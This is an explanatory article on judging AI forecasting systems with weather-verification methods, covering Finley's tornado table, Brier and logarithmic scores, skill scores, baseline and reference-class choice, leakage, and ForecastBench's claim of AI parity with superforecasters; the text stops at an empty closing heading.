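# Verifying AI forecasting skill with methods from weather forecast evaluation

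## What it means for a forecast to show skill

Forecast verification is the comparison of forecasts with what later happened, to judge how good the forecasts were. Meteorologists developed most of its methods, starting in the 1880s, because they forecast every day and soon learn the outcome. Researchers now face the same problem with AI forecasters, which are systems built on one or more large language models that give probabilities for real-world events such as elections, wars and price movements. A good score in a forecasting test is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, because several simple strategies also score well. Meteorologists encountered the best-known example in 1884.

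### Finley's tornadoes

In the spring of that year Sergeant J. P. Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps issued tornado forecasts twice a day for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Working from the latest weather map, Finley declared conditions in each district favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the three months of results into one table:

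| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 (28 + 2,680) of 2,803 occasions, or 96.6%. Two months after these results appeared, G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

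Finley's forecasts were informative. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, so a tornado was about 33 times as likely after a warning. Percentage correct hides this difference because nearly all of the correct forecasts were the 2,680 correct forecasts of "no tornado".

Gilbert corrected for luck by subtracting the hits that chance alone would produce. If 100 warnings fall at random among 2,803 occasions, 51 of which have tornadoes, about 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.8 of them will be hits. Gilbert subtracted this number from both the 28 hits and the 123 occasions on which a tornado was forecast or observed, which gives 26.2 / 121.2 = 0.216. He credited the excess over chance to "skill in inference", possibly the first use of "skill" in this field.

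The logician C. S. Peirce instead calculated what share of the forecasts would have to come from an infallible forecaster, with the rest coming from a random one, to reproduce Finley's table. That share is the fraction of tornadoes that Finley caught minus the fraction of quiet occasions with a false alarm, 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.523. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, proposed a third measure and got 0.142. Doolittle later turned against averaging easy and hard predictions together, and wrote that Finley had supplied a "much-needed illustration of the worthlessness of such computations".

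The same table yields scores of 0.966, 0.523, 0.216 and 0.142, all calculated correctly. The German meteorologist Köppen concluded that no single number could express the worth of a set of predictions, and recommended looking at the full table. The lesson that matters most for AI forecasters came from H. H. Clayton, who argued in 1889 that everyone ought to know the climate where they live, so forecasts gain value only where they do better than a plain statement of known climatic facts.

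### Probabilities, lead time, accuracy and skill

Finley's forecasts were yes or no, whereas a probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for an event that a question defines. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, write it as P(Z = 1 | I), where Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and I is the information available before the forecast. A question settles when its outcome becomes known. (Forecasting platforms say "resolves", but "resolution" has another meaning in meteorology.) Lead time, or horizon, is the time between the forecast and the outcome. A question such as "Will this happen before 2030?" can settle early as a yes, but as a no only at the deadline.

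Accuracy is how close forecasts are to outcomes. Skill is how much more accurate they are than a reference forecast that needs no insight. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide linked to the World Meteorological Organization, lists the usual references: random chance, persistence (conditions stay as they are) and climatology (the long-run frequency of the event). For world events, the equivalents of persistence and climatology are the status quo and the base rate. The distinction between accuracy and skill exists because some things are easy to forecast. Anyone can accurately predict clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, but doing so shows little skill because climatology gives the same forecast.

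Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance should happen. Calibration doesn't apply to Finley's forecasts because they were yes-or-no statements without probabilities.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau worried that verification was corrupting forecasts. Forecasters who know the scoring system, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed, may find it easier to work out which forecast scores best than to analyse the weather. Brier's proposal was to have them state probabilities and to score the squared error. In its usual modern form, with p for the stated probability and o for the outcome (1 or 0), the score over n forecasts is

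Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives three events probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose only the first one happens. The squared errors are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.01, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.047. Someone who says 0.5 every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's original version adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its values are twice as large.)

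The squared error removes the temptation that bothered Brier. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²
= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term does not depend on p, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when p = q, so forecasters get their best expected score only by stating the probability they believe. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) generalize this by calling a scoring rule proper if no other forecast has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

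Many natural-looking scoring rules are not strictly proper. Under the absolute error |p − o| instead of the squared error, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1. Percentage correct is proper but not strictly proper, because beliefs of 51% and 99% both count as "yes" and earn the same credit.

The logarithmic score, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, is also strictly proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. With the sign reversed so that lower is better, the three forecasts above score −ln 0.8 = 0.223, −ln 0.7 = 0.357 and −ln 0.9 = 0.105, with a mean of 0.228.

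The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge near certainty. If an event fails to happen, a forecaster who gave it 99% takes a Brier penalty of 0.980, barely less than the 0.998 for one who gave it 99.9%. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 6.9, and a forecaster who said 100% takes an infinite one. The Brier score is more forgiving of confident errors, but it is not very sensitive to skill on rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster with perfect foresight on the rare events and no insight into the coin flips gets a Brier score of 0.125. One who knows only the base rate of the rare events but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better overall score, about 0.10.

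Finley's table shows what probabilities add. Read as statements of 100% and 0%, the tornado forecasts have a Brier score of 0.034, nearly twice as bad as the 0.018 of a constant "no tornado". Now let the same warnings mean 28% and their absence 0.9%. The score drops to 0.0153, and beats the 0.0179 of someone who states the overall frequency of 1.8% on every occasion. This flatters Finley a little, since the percentages come from the outcomes themselves. Still, the maps and the judgments are the same in both readings, and only the second one lets the skill show. (The standard way to express such a comparison as one number, the skill score, comes in the next section.)

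### How an AI forecaster works

The simplest AI forecaster is a language model that takes a question and returns a probability. Most serious systems do much more. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one from the investment firm Bridgewater whose parts are fairly typical.

A language model learns nothing after its training ends, so it has to get recent news from search. In the Bridgewater system, the model chooses each search query based on earlier results. On one set of test questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.123 without search to 0.114. Using the same search provider with a handful of queries fixed in advance improved it only to 0.117.

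Several copies of the model then work on the question independently, because single runs are unstable. One run may miss a key article, another may use the wrong base rate, and the randomness in how models generate text sometimes produces a strange forecast. Averaging the runs helps a lot and is hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues had a language model read all the forecasts and pick a final number, it did worse than the plain average, apparently because it gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor model with a narrower job worked. It identified the points on which the runs disagreed, searched for evidence on those points, and only then produced a forecast.

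Language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%, perhaps 0.6 where the evidence supports 0.85, so the last step is a statistical adjustment that moves the system's probabilities away from 50%. One simple way to do this is to multiply the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by a constant. With a constant of 1.5, a forecast of 0.80 becomes 0.89 and a forecast of 0.50 doesn't change.

AI forecasting systems vary in design. *LEAP* (2026) has the model assess what each piece of evidence implies about the possible outcomes, and combines these assessments only at the end. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026), most winners of its tournaments for forecasting bots combine several forecasts, correct them afterwards and keep them between a minimum and a maximum. A score therefore measures the whole system, including its search engine and its corrections, and should not be credited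 to the language model alone.

### Live tests and tests on past events

The cleanest test is to give the system questions before anyone knows the answers, then wait for the outcomes. This can take months or years, so many studies use hindcasts (AI researchers call them "backtests"), which are forecasts of past events made as if the outcome were unknown. Hindcasts can be scored the same day, but they are a valid test only if the system had no information about the outcomes.

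ForecastBench (2025), created by the Forecasting Research Institute, is one of two live tests that come up repeatedly in this field. It issues new questions every two weeks, taking some from four forecasting platforms and generating others from five datasets, such as economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Epoch AI notes that it compares AI systems with the general public and with superforecasters, people selected for a top record in forecasting tournaments.

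FutureEval belongs to Metaculus, a platform where people publish forecasts. It runs major models with one fixed prompt on most of the platform's open questions. It also holds tournaments in which developers enter their own bots for prize money, and hand-picked professional forecasters answer some of the same questions.

### Four ways to score well without skill

An AI forecaster can score well on tests like these by repeating base rates or copying a market price, or through leakage or luck.

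When most of the events in a test are unlikely, a forecaster can score well just by giving the base rate. Paleka and colleagues imagine a papal conclave with 100 cardinals and one question about each: will this cardinal become pope? A forecaster who answers 1% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which cardinal is more likely to win. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster's calibration is worse, because one in five of the 10% forecasts comes true. The Brier score, where lower is better, ranks the two correctly, at 0.0085 and 0.0099, but both scores look very good beside the 0.25 of someone who always says 50%. Without the base-rate forecaster's score for comparison, a reader could easily mistake 0.0099 for a sign of great skill.

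An AI forecaster can just as easily copy a price from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens and the price serves as the crowd's probability. Many test questions come from such markets, and the forecaster may find the price through search or receive it in the prompt. It can then match the crowd by repeating the price. Alur and colleagues point to an earlier system that received the price and still did worse than the price alone.

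Leakage occurs when a forecaster receives information about the outcome that did not exist, or should not have been available, at the forecast date. Xu and colleagues distinguish leakage through the material a system consults from leakage through the model's training data. An ordinary search can cause the first kind. Suppose a hindcast is meant to withhold everything after July 2024 from a system and asks whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. The system searches for "Google stock price analysis", and the search engine, which dates web pages unreliably, returns an article that reports the answer.

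Adding questions to a test often does little to reduce the role of luck, because the outcomes are correlated. Many questions about American politics in 2025, for example, depended on who won the presidential election of November 2024. Suppose that an election with even odds decides every question in a test. An honest forecaster says 0.5 throughout and scores 0.25. A reckless one treats one candidate's victory as certain and scores either 0, which is perfect, or 1, for an expected score of 0.5. But if two reckless forecasters enter and pick opposite sides, one of them is sure to beat the honest one. Under a proper score, honest forecasts get the best expected score, but they don't necessarily have the best chance of coming first. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest who admitted to having played for the win. An AI system can come first in the same way without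 intending to, because if researchers test enough overconfident models, one will be overconfident in the right direction.

A live test keeps the outcome from leaking, since nobody has it yet. It does nothing about base rates, prices or luck.

### The separate problem of long lead times

An AI forecaster that passes on all four counts with questions that settle within weeks may still lack skill at longer lead times. In Köppen's figures from Hamburg for the summer of 1883, cold weather followed 95% of daily forecasts of cold and 8% of daily forecasts of warmth. For forecasts made a month in advance, the percentages were 54 and 50, so cold weather was almost as likely after a forecast of warmth as after a forecast of cold. A good record with the daily forecasts would not have shown this.

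Skill at forecasting world events may not fade in the same way or at the same speed as skill at forecasting weather. Some slow trends may be easier to predict over five years than over five weeks. But most of the evidence comes from short-range forecasts. Alur and colleagues, for example, built a harder test from 322 prediction-market questions that all settled between 2 April and 23 May 2025. Many of the questions that matter for AI strategy, such as when AI systems will reach a given level of ability or how governments will respond, take years to settle. An AI forecaster that starts making five-year forecasts in December 2026 will not have a full set of outcomes until December 2031, and by then its developers will probably have replaced it several times.

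## Choosing the baseline a forecaster must beat

The Brier skill score expresses a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast as one number:

Brier skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / reference's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster gets a skill score of 1, one who only matches the reference gets 0, and there is no lower limit. Finley's warnings, read as probabilities, score 1 − 0.0153/0.0179, or about 0.14. (The unrounded figures give 0.142, which Doolittle got by a different method.) Read as certainties, the same warnings score −0.90.

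The reference's score affects the result as much as the forecaster's does, so a weak reference can make an ordinary forecaster look skilful.

### Climatology, persistence and a mixture of the two

The US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* gives 30 years as the usual averaging period for climatology. A persistence forecast needs only the present state. For example, if a prime minister is in office today, the forecast is that they will still be in office on the settlement date.

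Which of the two is more accurate depends on how closely the later state follows the present one. Let r be the correlation between them, and π the base rate of a yes-or-no event. The expected Brier scores are

climatology: π(1 − π)
persistence: 2(1 − r) × π(1 − π)
mixture: (1 − r²) × π(1 − π)

A baseline can combine persistence, which forecasts that the present state (1 or 0) will continue, with climatology, which forecasts the base rate. The mixture gives weight r to the present state and weight 1 − r to the base rate, where r is the correlation between the present state and the outcome. Persistence beats climatology only when r is above 0.5, and the mixture is never worse than either.

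Suppose a border crossing is closed in 30% of months, and the correlation r between its status in one month and the next is 0.6. A mixture of persistence and climatology, with weight r on persistence, gives a 72% chance of closure next month if the crossing is closed now and 12% if it is open. The Brier score is 0.210 for climatology, 0.168 for persistence and 0.134 for the mixture. An AI forecaster with a Brier score of 0.126 then has a skill of 0.40 against climatology, 0.25 against persistence and 0.06 against the mixture.

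Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, argued for using the most accurate naive method as the standard, which in this case means 0.06. For El Niño, Knaff and Landsea (1997), in *An El Niño–Southern Oscillation Climatology and Persistence (CLIPER) Forecasting Scheme*, built a statistical forecast from persistence, the recent trend and climatology. They deliberately left out physical insight, which makes the scheme a demanding reference for models that are supposed to have it.

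The right mixture changes with lead time. If the crossing's status each month depends only on its status the month before, r falls to about 0.05 at six months, and the forecast for a crossing that is closed now drops from 72% to 33%, close to the base rate.

Forecasts of share prices show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Tan, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, had language models predict the prices of large companies' shares three days ahead. The most accurate predictions they list, from Claude Sonnet 5 with access to news, were off by 2.61% on average. Predicting the historical average price gave an error of 4.87%, and repeating the last price gave 2.54%. The model's skill score is therefore 0.46 against the average and −0.03 against the last price. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains that when a series is close to a random walk, complicated methods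 also mostly follow the last value, and improve on it by small percentages if at all.

### Ratios in small samples

Dividing one score by another can bias the result when there are few forecasts. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, considers two equally good forecasters of a continuous quantity, with independent, normally distributed errors. The skill score of one against the other should average zero, but its expected value over N forecasts is 1 − N/(N − 2), which is −0.25 for 10 forecasts and −0.02 for 100. The bias arises because a lucky run by the reference forecaster makes the denominator small and the ratio very large, while an unlucky run can only push the ratio down towards zero. The difference between the two scores does not have this bias. Wheatcroft's simulations found the same problem with Brier skill scores.

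Rare events make skill scores even less reliable, as JWGFVR warns. Suppose a test has 50 independent questions, each with a 2% chance of resolving yes, and the reference forecast is always 2%. In 36% of such tests, no event happens. The reference then scores 0.0004 and a forecaster who always said 4% scores 0.0016. The skill score is −3, even though the two scores differ by only 0.0012.

Differences have a weakness too, because an improvement of 0.02 is large if the reference scores 0.05 and modest if it scores 0.25. The safest approach is to publish both raw scores and their difference with a margin of error, and to keep the ratio for large tests. Wheatcroft points out that even in a large test, a skill score of 1 would require certainty about every outcome. When events depend partly on chance, 0.1 may be close to the best anyone could do.

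### Skill that comes from pooling

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet covered by ocean except for two small islands, where forecasters can do no better than state each island's climate. The event to forecast is a daily maximum temperature above zero, which is common on the warm island and rare on the cold one. Forecasts drawn from each island's climate should show no skill. But when Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days and pooled the islands, the usual scores showed positive skill, which grew as they made the two climates more different.

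The same thing can happen in a test of AI forecasters. Suppose half the questions belong to a class with a base rate of 10% and half to a class with a base rate of 90%. A forecaster who knows only this says 10% to every question in the first class, for an expected Brier score of

0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09

A test might draw half its questions from a class where 10% resolve yes and half from a class where 90% do. A forecaster who always gives the class's base rate gets a Brier score of 0.09 in both classes. The base rate of the whole test is 50%, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster's skill score against that baseline is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64, which looks excellent. The skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.09 = 0 if the baseline is each class's own base rate.

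Chance within the classes accounts for 0.09 of the 0.25. The other 0.16 is the variance of the base rates, which each lie 0.4 away from 0.5. A forecaster gains the whole 0.16 by recognising which class a question belongs to and forecasting that class's base rate.

Pooling also makes real differences between forecasters look smaller. Suppose a second forecaster has some insight into individual cases and cuts the error from 0.09 to 0.072. Measured against the class rates, its skill is 0.20, while the first forecaster's is zero. On the pooled measure, the second forecaster scores 0.71 and the first scores 0.64.

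The effect is large in real weather data. Hamill and Juras calculated Gilbert's score, now called the equitable threat score, for 25 winters of US forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day. The score was about 0.415 when they put all locations in one table, but about 0.28 when they divided the locations into six groups by how often such rain falls and averaged the groups' scores.

Hamill and Juras suggest scoring the reference with each class's own rate, or calculating a skill score for each class and averaging the scores. The first method still gives more weight to classes with base rates near 50%, because the reference makes its largest errors there. The second avoids this, but an unusual result in a small class can easily distort the average. An evaluator can also redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere. For world events, this could mean asking whether deaths in a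 conflict will exceed that conflict's own monthly median rather than 100. Whatever the method, Hamill and Juras advise first checking that climatology itself scores zero.

### Building a reference for world events

Question templates, such as those ForecastBench uses to generate questions from datasets, come closest to a weather station's records. If the template is "Will this series be higher in 30 days than it is today?", an evaluator can apply it to every past month of the series and count how often the answer was yes. Each template and lead time needs its own count. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests models on events in a simulated world, difficulty varied with both. Technologies were fairly predictable, while treasuries and numbers of cities were more exposed to disruption.

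For a question without a template, the evaluator can look for comparable past situations and count how often the status quo lasted for the length of time the question covers. If 45 of 50 similar ceasefires survived another three months, the reference forecast for a new one is 90%.

For questions about numerical thresholds, the baseline should be an extrapolation. For example, a forecaster might be asked whether a share index now at 6,000 will be above 6,050 in ten trading days. If daily changes are independent with a standard deviation of 1%, the standard deviation over ten days is 1% × √10 = 3.2%, or about 190 points. The threshold is therefore 50/190 = 0.26 standard deviations away, which gives a probability of about 40% that the index ends above it. For a series with a strong seasonal pattern, such as electricity demand, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* recommends starting from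 the value at the same point in the last season.

The reference must also account for the time remaining. Suppose 20% of questions of the form "Will this happen within a year?" resolve as yes, and the event is equally likely at any time. With a fraction f of the year left and no event so far, the probability is 1 − 0.8^f, which falls to 5.4% after nine months. A reference forecast that stays at 20% then has an expected Brier score of 0.073, whereas a forecaster who adjusts only for the date gets 0.051, an apparent skill of 0.29. This could inflate many results. Tan and colleagues scored event forecasts at six points in the life of each question, and the errors of models with access to news fell as settlement approached. A raw score doesn't separate improvement due to the news from improvement the models could have made using only the date.

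The assumption of equal likelihood fails for scheduled events such as elections and interest-rate decisions, so these need their own classes. A market price, where one exists, already reflects most of this information and is a much harder baseline to beat.

### Who chooses the class

Most questions belong to many classes at once. For example, a question might ask whether a certain prime minister will leave office within a year. Suppose that 20% of all prime ministers do, as do 35% of those who lead coalitions, and three of the five on record whose coalition had just lost its majority. If this prime minister stays, a reference forecast based on one of these rates incurs a squared-error penalty of 0.04, 0.12 or 0.36, respectively. A forecaster who said 30% incurs 0.09, and so loses to the first reference and beats the other two. The wording of the question doesn't determine which reference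 is right, a difficulty known as the reference class problem.

A base rate from a broad reference class leaves out relevant facts, but a narrow class has few past cases, which makes the baseline easier to beat. If the evaluator estimates a base rate p from n independent past cases, the baseline's expected Brier score is p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n). A forecaster who knows only the true rate then appears to have a skill of 1/(n + 1), which is 0.17 with five past cases and 0.02 with fifty. Taking the class rates from the test questions themselves understates skill, as Hamill and Juras warn, because the baseline then contains some of the answers.

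A test by Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, shows both effects in real data. Nel put 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi to five models. All the questions settled in October and November 2025, and 40% settled as yes. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.227. Nel compared it with a constant 40%, but the published yes rates for the 13 categories allow two other comparisons:

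| Reference | Reference's Brier score | Skill of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% for every question | 0.240 | 0.06 |
| The yes rate of the question's category | 0.224 | −0.01 |
| The same, leaving out the question itself | 0.246 | 0.08 |

(The science category has only one question, so in the last row that question gets the overall rate.) All three calculations are legitimate, but they give different answers on whether Claude had any skill. Most of the categories are tiny, and when each question is left out of its own reference rate, the category rates do worse than the constant 40%. A test of 300 questions is too small to show whether Claude had skill; that would take category rates from a long record of earlier Kalshi questions.

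Nel had no obvious reason to favour one of these references over another. A developer promoting a product does, and can try several classes after the outcomes are known and publish the most flattering comparison. Having someone else fix the classes, the data and the formula before the forecasts begin would guard against this. Murphy's rule needs the same precaution. An evaluator should pick the most accurate naive method using earlier questions, because picking it from results on the test gives the reference the benefit of hindsight.

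### How AI forecasters compare with simple baselines

Nel reports that the other four models did far worse than the base rate, with skill scores from −0.41 to −0.80. The prompt called for a yes-or-no answer, followed by the model's confidence that the answer was yes. The scores are probably this low because the models instead gave their confidence in whichever answer they had chosen, so that a confident "no" counted as a confident "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50% on only one question, yet its published accuracy figures imply that it answered "no" about 230 times. The other three models also answered "no" far more often than they gave probabilities below 50%.

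In a larger test with a clearer result, Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the text of questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search. On about 1,500 questions that settled after mid-2025, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, against 0.216 for the overall base rate, which is a skill of 0.11 to 0.15. Of two older and smaller Qwen models, one roughly matched the base rate and the other did worse. Three of the Claude models had training data from after June 2025, so some leakage is possible, but the best score came from Opus 4.1, whose data ended in March 2025. A more serious worry is that the base rate is pooled across nine topics, from cryptocurrency to weather, so a model could beat it just by knowing which topics resolve to yes more often.

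Scores differed much more between topics than between Claude models. Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports, while the best and worst Claude models were only 0.009 apart overall. The ranking of topics also changed between models. Geopolitics was the best topic for Opus 4.1 but the worst for Opus 4.6, which scored 0.229 on the same 34 questions.

Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found a similar spread across 150 questions from the first half of 2025, with 25 on each of six topics. Without news, GPT-5 was right on 84% of the questions about geopolitics, 56% about finance and 52% about sports. Giving four models news articles raised their average share of right answers on some topics, such as finance (from 47% to 59%), and lowered it on others, such as entertainment (from 63% to 49%). With 25 questions per topic, each of GPT-5's percentages has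 a margin of error of roughly 15 to 20 points.

These figures measure the models' accuracy, which may be high even where they had little skill. If 21 of the 25 geopolitical questions settled as no, someone who always answered "no" would also have been right 84% of the time, just as Gilbert's constant "no tornado" beat Finley. One of Karkar and Chopra's examples suggests that forecasting the status quo would have been hard to beat. A model correctly answered no when asked whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, but switched to yes after reading headlines that such an increase was likely.

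Language models have struggled to beat specialised statistical models at forecasting numerical series. Xu and colleagues found little evidence that adding language models to a forecasting system improves on those models. Tan and colleagues, however, report a clear success outside financial markets. In hourly weather forecasts for the next three days, Claude Opus 5 had an average error of 0.81 standard deviations when it saw only past measurements and 0.64 when it also saw news, compared with 0.69 for Chronos-2, the best purely numerical model. For electricity demand, the corresponding errors were 0.48, 0.42 and 0.47. But the weather news included warnings and outlooks from the US National Weather Service, which Chronos-2 could not read, so part of Claude's advantage probably came from passing on what meteorologists had already forecast. The official forecast would therefore have been the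 fair baseline for the weather test.

### When finding the base rate is part of the skill

One can object that a base-rate reference treats forecasters unfairly. A meteorologist can look up average July rainfall in a table, but nobody publishes a table of how often coalitions collapse. Someone has to decide which past cases are similar and count how many had the same outcome, and this is a large part of forecasting world events well. If an evaluator does this work to build the reference, an AI forecaster that did the same work unaided gets no credit for it.

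The objection is correct, and the best response is to use two references, a crude one such as a constant 50% and a careful one such as the base rate of each class. In the example with two classes, the constant 50% scores 0.25, the base rates score 0.09 and the more insightful forecaster scores 0.072. That forecaster improves on the constant 50% by 0.178, of which 0.16 comes from knowing the base rates and 0.018 from knowing something about the individual cases. Score differences add up in this way, unlike skill scores. Someone who doesn't have the base rates benefits from the full 0.178, while an analyst who already has them gains only 0.018.

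Comparing a forecaster with a careful reference forecast measures what the forecaster knows about a case beyond what is true of its class. The result depends on how the evaluator defines the class. Defining a class such as "coalitions whose junior partner has just threatened to leave" already takes some of the analysis a forecaster would do, and if an expert keeps refining the classes, the reference becomes a competing expert forecast. Knaff and Landsea's restriction is a useful guide: a reference should rest on counts and mechanical rules that anyone could apply without understanding the subject.

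The distinction matters most for questions that have no good reference class. A forecaster that owes nearly all of its improvement to base rates may still be useful for future questions about elections or share prices. But its record is much weaker evidence that it can predict whether a government will nationalise an AI company, because there are few past cases to count and people will disagree about which are comparable.

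## Testing whether an AI adds anything to the market price

Anyone can read a prediction market's price for free, so when a question has a market, an AI forecaster is useful only if its forecasts contain information that the price doesn't reflect. ForecastBench has the best public data for checking this, because its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, shows entrants the price and publishes their forecasts.

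### How ForecastBench works

A round of ForecastBench has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates by filling in templates with data from Wikipedia or data on conflicts, the economy and share prices. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives an example from September 2025: will the Philippines have more riots in the 30 days before 27 December than its 30-day average over the past year? Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years away.

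The other 250 are market questions, which come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. They include "Will a human step foot on Mars by 2030?" and take a single forecast. (Metaculus combines people's forecasts and has no trading, but ForecastBench treats its crowd forecast as a price.)

The organisers assemble each set of questions ten days before the forecasts are due and record the market price on that day. Entrants to the tournament leaderboard, who may use any tools, see this price with the question. A separate baseline leaderboard tracks plain language models, which get neither the price nor search.

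The human baseline comes from a single exercise in July 2024, in which about 40 superforecasters answered 200 questions. They too could see the market price. Each question received about eight forecasts, and ForecastBench uses the median. In the first ForecastBench results, the superforecasters did clearly better than the best language model (p < 0.001). If the two were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand tests.

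Some market questions take years to settle. Under the original rules, an open question is scored as if the latest crowd forecast were the outcome, because crowd forecasts tend to move towards the truth. This favours anyone who repeats the market price, since their penalty is only the squared distance the price has moved since the forecast.

### Scoring forecasters on different questions

The superforecasters and today's AI systems have not answered any of the same questions. One group may have had easier questions, so ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the squared error. The result is the difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which comes in two versions.

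For market questions in the tournament, difficulty is the market's own squared error. With m for the price on the day forecasts are due,

adjusted score = average of [(p − o)² − (m − o)²]

A negative score means the forecaster beat the market. Comparing humans with AI this way assumes that markets were equally hard to beat in 2024 and 2026. If prices have become more accurate, beating the market by a given margin is harder now than it was for the superforecasters.

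Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and noise. Forecasters who took part in several rounds make it possible to compare others who never answered the same questions. Suppose the superforecasters beat an old model by 0.05 in one round, and a new model beats the same old model by 0.04 in a later round. The method puts the superforecasters 0.01 ahead of the new model. But if outdated knowledge worsened the old model's score by 0.02 in the later round, the new model's real lead over it was 0.02, and the superforecasters should be 0.03 ahead of the new model. ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding models from its estimates of question difficulty a year after their training data ends.

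In the pseudonymous forum post *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) works through the benchmark's code and data and notes that the baseline leaderboard uses this second method for market questions too. The institute told Dominus that it would be unfair to judge models without tools against the market price.

The published figure is the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, introduced in March 2026:

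Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

ForecastBench's index gives 50 to someone who always says 50% and 100 to someone with perfect foresight. The superforecasters' overall Brier score of 0.086 converts to an index of 70.6, and the best AI systems at the time had a Brier score of 0.103, which converts to 67.9. Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the index was strictly proper, but corrected this after two readers objected. On a single question, the index is a rescaled absolute error, which rewards exaggerated forecasts. ForecastBench takes the square root only after averaging over hundreds of questions, so the ranking is the same as under the Brier score and the incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears.

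The overall score weights market and dataset questions equally. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had settled, and together they counted as much as the superforecasters' 521 results on dataset questions.

### The claim of parity

In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench's tournament leaderboard, GPT-4.5, had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. The following March, the Forecasting Research Institute projected from its trend line that AI would catch up in May 2027, with an interval from April 2026 to May 2028. On 16 July 2026, near the early end of that interval, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters.

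The best entry was from Cassi AI, a forecasting company. A one-sided test of the hypothesis that Cassi's system and the superforecasters are equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is low enough to reject equal accuracy, but they don't establish it either, since a test with few enough questions would fail to separate almost any two forecasters. A p-value of 0.14 is quite compatible with the DeepMind system being somewhat worse than the superforecasters.

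Cassi's system was also the first that the institute named as ranking above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like judgment than dataset questions, because dataset questions mostly reward looking up data and working out base rates, which language models do well. On dataset questions alone, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, but that leaderboard can change quickly. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four DeepMind models were above the superforecasters on it in March 2026, and three had dropped below by mid-April as more questions settled.

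The institute listed several caveats to its results. It last collected superforecasts in 2024, and the statistical link between those forecasts and the present weakens with time. The ranking could change as more questions are settled. The confidence intervals also overlap so much that the results fit parity better than AI superiority.

ForecastBench announced a new superforecaster round for fall 2026, but no results had appeared by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* on 19 November that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance". The latest ForecastBench evidence at that time was still the July post.

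### Good Judgment's reply

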